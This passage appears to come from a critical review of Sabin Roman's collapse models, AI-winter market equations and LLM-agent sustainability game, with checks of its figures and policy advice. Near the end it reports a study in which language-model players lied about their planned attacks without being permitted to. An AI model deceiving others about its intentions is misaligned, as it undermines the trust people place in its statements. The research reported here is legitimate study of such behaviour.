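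The theory could still be proved wrong if someone fixed the measures in advance. A society that collapsed while the returns on its main institution were rising would be a counterexample. So would one whose returns fell for centuries without a collapse, unless it had found a way to simplify. The Eastern Roman Empire would be a good test, since it inherited the same army, coinage and bureaucracy and outlived the Western Empire by almost a thousand years, but Roman and Palmer deliberately left it out. The theory should also explain collapses better than bad luck does. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) cites the historian J. B. Bury, who argued in 1923 that the Roman Empire fell because several unrelated misfortunes came at about the same time.

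Roman and Bertolotti's one numerical check is that the 290 years (or 280) from the chaotic model are compatible with the average lifespan of empires, 220 years. Even if the chaos is real, this is very weak evidence, because the inverse of a Lyapunov exponent measures how fast forecasts go wrong, not how long something lasts. For the solar system it is about five million years, yet the planets have been orbiting for more than four billion.

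The figure also depends on parameter values that do not come from any real society. Halving all the rates in the model would change 290 years to 580. Other settings that Roman and Bertolotti tried gave 300 to 1,000 years. Because the parameters can be chosen so freely, it is not surprising that one result is near 220.

### Existential risk and growth

In *What could drive humans to extinction?*, a Live Science article from the time of the Covid pandemic, Roman called most existential risks "self-created" and compared civilisation to a line of dominoes, where the danger lies less in the first push than in how easily the whole line falls. Roman thought people could do little about external threats but could change how society works. Roman said that "a bit too much hinges on perpetual economic growth" and suggested optimising something else.

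Roman makes a similar case at more length in the 2023 chapter. He doubts that a solar flare, an asteroid or a series of volcanic eruptions would be enough to cause a global collapse, and worries more about the fragility of the systems they would hit. He is also sceptical of attempts to calculate humanity's future from its age alone. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used this method to estimate, with 95% confidence, that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Roman objects that so wide a range is barely informative, and that the method ignores nearly all the evidence about what makes societies collapse.

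Roman's models of past societies support part of this view. In the farming models, a society's own harvesting can cause it to collapse without any outside shock, and a lower extraction rate would prevent the collapse. This fits the comparison with dominoes. But external threats are not necessarily beyond our control. In 2022, for instance, a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

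The models are much less informative about economic growth. None of them includes an economy that aims to grow, or technology that lets people produce more from the same resources. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) points out that modern societies are far larger and more interdependent than the ones Tainter studied, and that innovation can delay diminishing returns, as Tainter accepted. But the farming models may be too optimistic about a modern economy, because they assume resources that grow back, unlike oil and metal ores. Roman acknowledges that the interconnectedness of modern society makes it harder to model.

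The claim that most existential risks are self-created does not depend on Roman's models. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI are all human inventions, and their danger does not come from harvesting a resource too fast. Whether less growth would make them safer is a separate question. Growth helps pay for new weapons, but also for vaccines and asteroid defences, and Roman's models of past societies include none of these.

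## Technology booms, AI winters and machine learning

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after high expectations. One began in the late 1980s, after companies and governments had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to do a specialist's job. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti use three small models to work out when a technology market is likely to boom and crash. The paper appeared in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025, and a preprint followed in February 2026.

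### How technologies help each other grow

The diffusion model has ten technologies, each with links to about five related ones. Every technology has a level of development (y), which can stand for performance, production or demand, and a ceiling on that level (u), which Roman and Bertolotti call the market's capacity or size:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u)

du/dt = σ × (sum of the neighbours' leads over this technology), or zero if the sum is negative

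A technology's development speeds up at first, then levels off near a ceiling set by its market size. The ceiling rises only while the technology is, on balance, behind its neighbours. If the diffusion rate σ is 0.01, the ceiling of a technology 10 units behind each of five neighbours rises by 0.5 units per unit of time. Ceilings never fall, so a technology can stall but not decline.

Roman and Bertolotti expect language models to develop much as computer chips have, with shortages of data or computing power interrupting progress until advances in related fields restart it. Clock speed and single-thread performance have levelled off, but the number of transistors on a chip kept rising because manufacturers added more cores.

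In the simulations, technologies stagnated earlier and at a lower level with fast growth and slow diffusion than with slow growth and fast diffusion. Speeding up just one technology also reduced overall development. This follows from the equations, although Roman and Bertolotti call it surprising. Ceilings rise only while some technologies are behind others, and fast growth leaves less time for them to rise. For a given network and starting point, the final level depends only on the ratio σ/r. Doubling both rates brings the technologies to the same level in half the time.

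They compare fast growth and slow diffusion to the private AI industry, where companies merge and guard their intellectual property, and the opposite case to universities, which share code and findings. This is only an analogy, since they did not measure either rate.

### A business cycle that resembles a collapse

The business-cycle model follows a single market of fixed size:

dx/dt = b·z − d·x

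dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u) − α·x·y

dz/dt = α·x·y − c·z

These equations are close to the ones that Roman and Bertolotti used for societies in 2023:

| Symbol | Model of societies | Business-cycle model |
|---|---|---|
| x | Population, or capacity to extract resources | Supply |
| y | Resources | Demand |
| z | Returns | Investment |
| α | Extraction rate | Investment rate |
| K or u | Maximum resources | Market size |

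Demand here means what people still want to buy. Sales use it up, and it recovers slowly, as when games console owners start to want the next one. Sales also attract investment, which pays for more supply. Because supply and investment take time to fall, companies keep producing a lot after most customers have already bought. In Roman's model of Easter Island, the population overshot because of a similar lag.

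The models differ in how x grows and how quickly it uses up y. In both, the steady level of y is cd/(αb), and the lowest viable α is cd/(b × ceiling).

Roman and Bertolotti set b to 0.025, c and d to 0.05, r to 0.01 and the market size to 100. Steady unmet demand is then 0.1/α. At α = 0.001 this equals the whole market, and below that value supply dies out because sales do not attract enough investment to sustain it. At α = 0.002, unmet demand is 50 and steady supply reaches its maximum of 2.5 units. More eager investment (a higher α) then reduces steady supply, just as faster harvesting eventually reduces the steady population in the model of societies.

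The steady state gives way to a limit cycle, through a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, at:

α_c = [c² + 3cd + d² + √(c⁴ + 6c³d + 11c²d² + 6cd³ + d⁴ + 4cdr(c + d))]/(2bu)

With the values above, the numerator is 0.0125 + 0.0129 = 0.0254 and the denominator is 5, so α_c is about 0.0051. Steady demand at that point is about 19.7 and supply has fallen to 1.6. The market therefore becomes unstable, without any outside shock, once unmet demand is below roughly a fifth of the market's size.

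In the equations, α sets both how fast sales use up demand and how strongly they attract investment. Roman and Bertolotti made the two rates equal for simplicity. This doesn't affect the threshold, which depends only on the investment rate. The other rate only changes the scale on which supply and investment are measured.

### Booms and busts in linked markets

In the combined model, every technology has its own supply, demand and investment, and its market size grows by diffusion. With α and σ both at 0.001, demand overshoots and then settles. If σ is 0.005 instead, irregular booms and busts appear, and each is generally larger than the last.

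Roman and Bertolotti describe this as chaos, based on two runs with slightly different starting demand that drifted apart, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.001 per unit of time. This is weaker evidence than usual, because the gap can also widen if the swings are just getting bigger.

The instability appears at α = 0.001, a fifth of the threshold for a single market, probably because the markets grow. The threshold is inversely proportional to market size, so at α = 0.001 a single market becomes unstable when its size passes about 508, and diffusion keeps making markets bigger. A richer Easter Island was more likely to collapse for the same reason.

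The threshold is lower still in networks where a few technologies are hubs with very many links, even if the average number of links is the same. Roman and Bertolotti attribute this to hubs synchronising and amplifying local booms. A hub also adds up the leads of many neighbours, so its market can grow faster.

They report that the chaos is temporary and that demand eventually collapses to zero. In the equations, though, the collapse cannot be permanent, because once supply has dwindled, any remaining demand grows again at about 1% per unit of time. The zero in the simulations must be either a very long slump or a numerical error.

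Roman and Bertolotti compared their model with the market for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are tradable digital certificates of ownership, mostly for art and collectibles. They plotted 6.1 million NFT transactions from June 2017 to April 2021, found a similar pattern of sharp, growing booms and busts, and inferred that investment or diffusion in the market was high. They compared the curves by eye and did not estimate either rate, so many other models of speculation might fit the data equally well. The NFT market crashed in 2022, but the data end too early to test the final collapse that the model predicts.

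### Is a new AI winter coming?

Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new AI winter is "not inevitable but remains structurally plausible". They say its timing and severity are uncertain and that the model does not predict a date. It cannot, because they chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not calibrate them to AI or any other industry. Just above the threshold, one cycle in a single market takes about 450 units of time, but a unit could be a day or a month.

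They also see parallels with the 1980s, when investment in expert systems was excessive, a few firms and laboratories did most of the research, nearly everyone relied on the same rule-based approach, and demand depended on hype. They acknowledge that the AI winter had deeper intellectual causes, which their models leave out.

It is unclear whether the central assumption, that supply uses up demand, holds for AI. The assumption suits consoles, which people buy once every few years. But someone who gets a useful answer from a chatbot may ask another question straight away, and a company that automates one task may want to automate more. Roman and Bertolotti accept that their equations probably suit some industries better than others.

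High spending does not show that AI is past the threshold either. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm Gartner expected worldwide AI spending to reach nearly $1.5 trillion that year and pass $2 trillion in 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia's share price rose 16-fold in the three years to October 2025. But the threshold concerns α, which is how strongly sales attract new investment, and nobody has estimated α for AI.

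Roman and Bertolotti also suggest that diminishing returns, architectural limits and a shortage of data could lead to a downturn in AI investment. Capabilities show no sign of levelling off so far, and Roman and Bertolotti acknowledge that the data on language models show only the first part of the pattern they expect. The case for saturation therefore rests on expected limits rather than an observed slowdown. The data are still compatible with the diffusion model, because growth towards a ceiling can look steady until the ceiling is close.

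AI funding could also crash while capabilities were still improving, for example if AI companies earned less than investors expected. The models allow this. The busts in the combined model are in demand, supply and investment, while the diffusion model, where y can stand for performance, has stalls but no declines. Investment does not improve the technology in any of the models. Internet use likewise kept growing after technology shares crashed in 2000. A funding crash would probably slow AI research, since training large AI systems is expensive, but the size of the slowdown cannot be estimated from the models described here.

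### Testing the policy advice

Roman and Bertolotti recommend slower investment, more sharing of innovation through open standards and interoperable products, and public funding for basic research during downturns. They think competition between companies and countries currently pushes in the opposite direction.

The advice on investment follows directly from the threshold, but the models include almost none of the benefits of faster investment, such as better medicines or cheaper software. They therefore cannot show whether a smoother path would be worth the delay.

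The advice on diffusion is harder to defend, because more diffusion prolongs growth in the diffusion model but causes booms and busts in the combined model. Both effects occur because diffusion makes markets larger. Roman and Bertolotti answer that the shape of the network matters too. The threshold rises if open standards let many technologies connect directly to each other, so that no single platform is a hub, and falls if technologies consolidate around a few dominant platforms.

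Open standards are only a partial answer, because they would probably also increase σ, which makes booms and busts more likely. Roman and Bertolotti do not calculate which effect is larger. Their main example of chaos uses a network with no hubs to disperse, since every technology has about the same number of links, and raising σ from 0.001 to 0.005 still destabilises it. The models support breaking up hubs more clearly than they support increasing diffusion.

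The case for public funding is stronger than it appears in the paper. The equations leave out public funding, but it is easy to add as a constant stream of investment that does not depend on sales. In a single market with α at 0.01, about twice the threshold, a stream worth roughly 5% of all new investment is enough to make the steady state stable again, because supply then follows sales less closely. This calculation assumes that public money works like private investment, whereas basic research takes much longer to turn into products.

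### The sustainability game

In *Balancing long-term and short-term strategies in a sustainability game*, Bertolotti and Roman (2024) studied collapse by simulating competition between players. Each player owns clean industry, polluting industry and weapons. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, and so do weapons unless the player has enough clean industry to support them. Players can attack their neighbours and seize their industry. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses.

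Of 100,000 runs, 84% ended with several survivors, 14% with a collapse and 2% with a single winner. Even in the runs with several survivors, only about one player in seven survived on average. The 84% figure also depends heavily on the range of starting conditions. Collapse was less likely when players looked further ahead and adapted faster. This result is partly built into the model, because players could only learn to become more sustainable.

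In a 2025 version, *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini make the players' decisions. When they told every player to favour clean industry, several survived in each of the 50 runs. When they assigned a mixture of seven strategies, two of the most aggressive lasted longest on average. When they assigned no strategy, several players survived in 38.78% of runs and none survived in the rest.

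The experiment by Bertolotti and colleagues supports their conclusion that unguided language models can spontaneously coordinate on sustainable behaviour, but the models failed more often than they succeeded. It used GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even in early 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a few lines of instruction can completely change how a group of AI agents behaves.

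Bertolotti has continued this work without Roman. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues falsely told the players that clean energy regenerates the biosphere and let them announce their next attacks. Some players lied about their plans even without permission to lie, but the announcements still reduced the risk of extinction.

### Power laws, animal populations and a climate index

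*A Master Equation for Power Laws*, a more general recent paper by Roman and Bertolotti, derives an equation for how many cascades of each size to expect over time. A cascade is a chain of events that ends when a system returns to its initial state. One version of their argument gives a power law with an exponent of 2, so cascades ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. This agrees well with several real distributions, including the sizes of deadly conflicts. The equation also works with any other exponent, so agreement with a particular data set is only weak evidence for the mechanism.

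Roman (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Models for Unimodal Time Series*, dealt with cases where the only data are a single rise and fall. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the curve that assumes as little as possible beyond what is already known. Here, what is known is that the quantity starts and ends near zero. If time runs from 0 to 1, one solution is proportional to:

exp(−a/x − b/(1 − x))

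The curve peaks at √a/(√a + √b), so a and b set how early the peak comes and how sharp it is. Roman fitted such curves to Universe 25, a mouse colony that died out despite unlimited food, and to the reindeer of St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, whose numbers grew from 29 in 1944 to about 6,000 in 1963 and fell to 42 by 1966. In tests on artificial data, the two-parameter curves generally matched shapes from other families better than rival three-parameter curves did. They summarise a collapse well but cannot be used to warn of one, because the modeller has to assume that the fall will happen and estimate when it will end.

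The climate work is easier to check because the right answers are known. The Universal Thermal Climate Index expresses how hot or cold the weather feels, based on temperature, wind, humidity and radiation. The full calculation simulates the human body and is slow, so forecasters normally use a formula with 210 coefficients. In *Approximating the universal thermal climate index using sparse regression with orthogonal polynomials* (2025), Roman, Todorovski and colleagues looked for a better formula of the same size. They started with 1,001 possible terms and used a method that penalises large coefficients and reduces most of them to zero.

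The new formula has 209 coefficients. Its typical error (root mean square) is 0.88°C, compared with 1.17°C for the old one, and errors above 3°C fall from 2.2% of cases to 0.5%. On 1,000 separate test values that were not used to build the formula, the typical error fell from 2.77°C to 0.96°C. Roman's models of past societies have never been tested in this way.

### Public statements on AI safety

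Roman does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment, safety or governance beyond the advice in the AI winter paper, which concerns economic instability, not dangerous AI systems. The closest is a suggestion by Bertolotti and colleagues that tests like the sustainability game could help assess alignment in groups of language models. CSER's profile of Roman contains no views on these subjects. An incomplete bibliography in the CSAuthors database, *Sabin Roman*, lists seven computer-science papers from 2021 to 2025, none with a title about alignment or governance.
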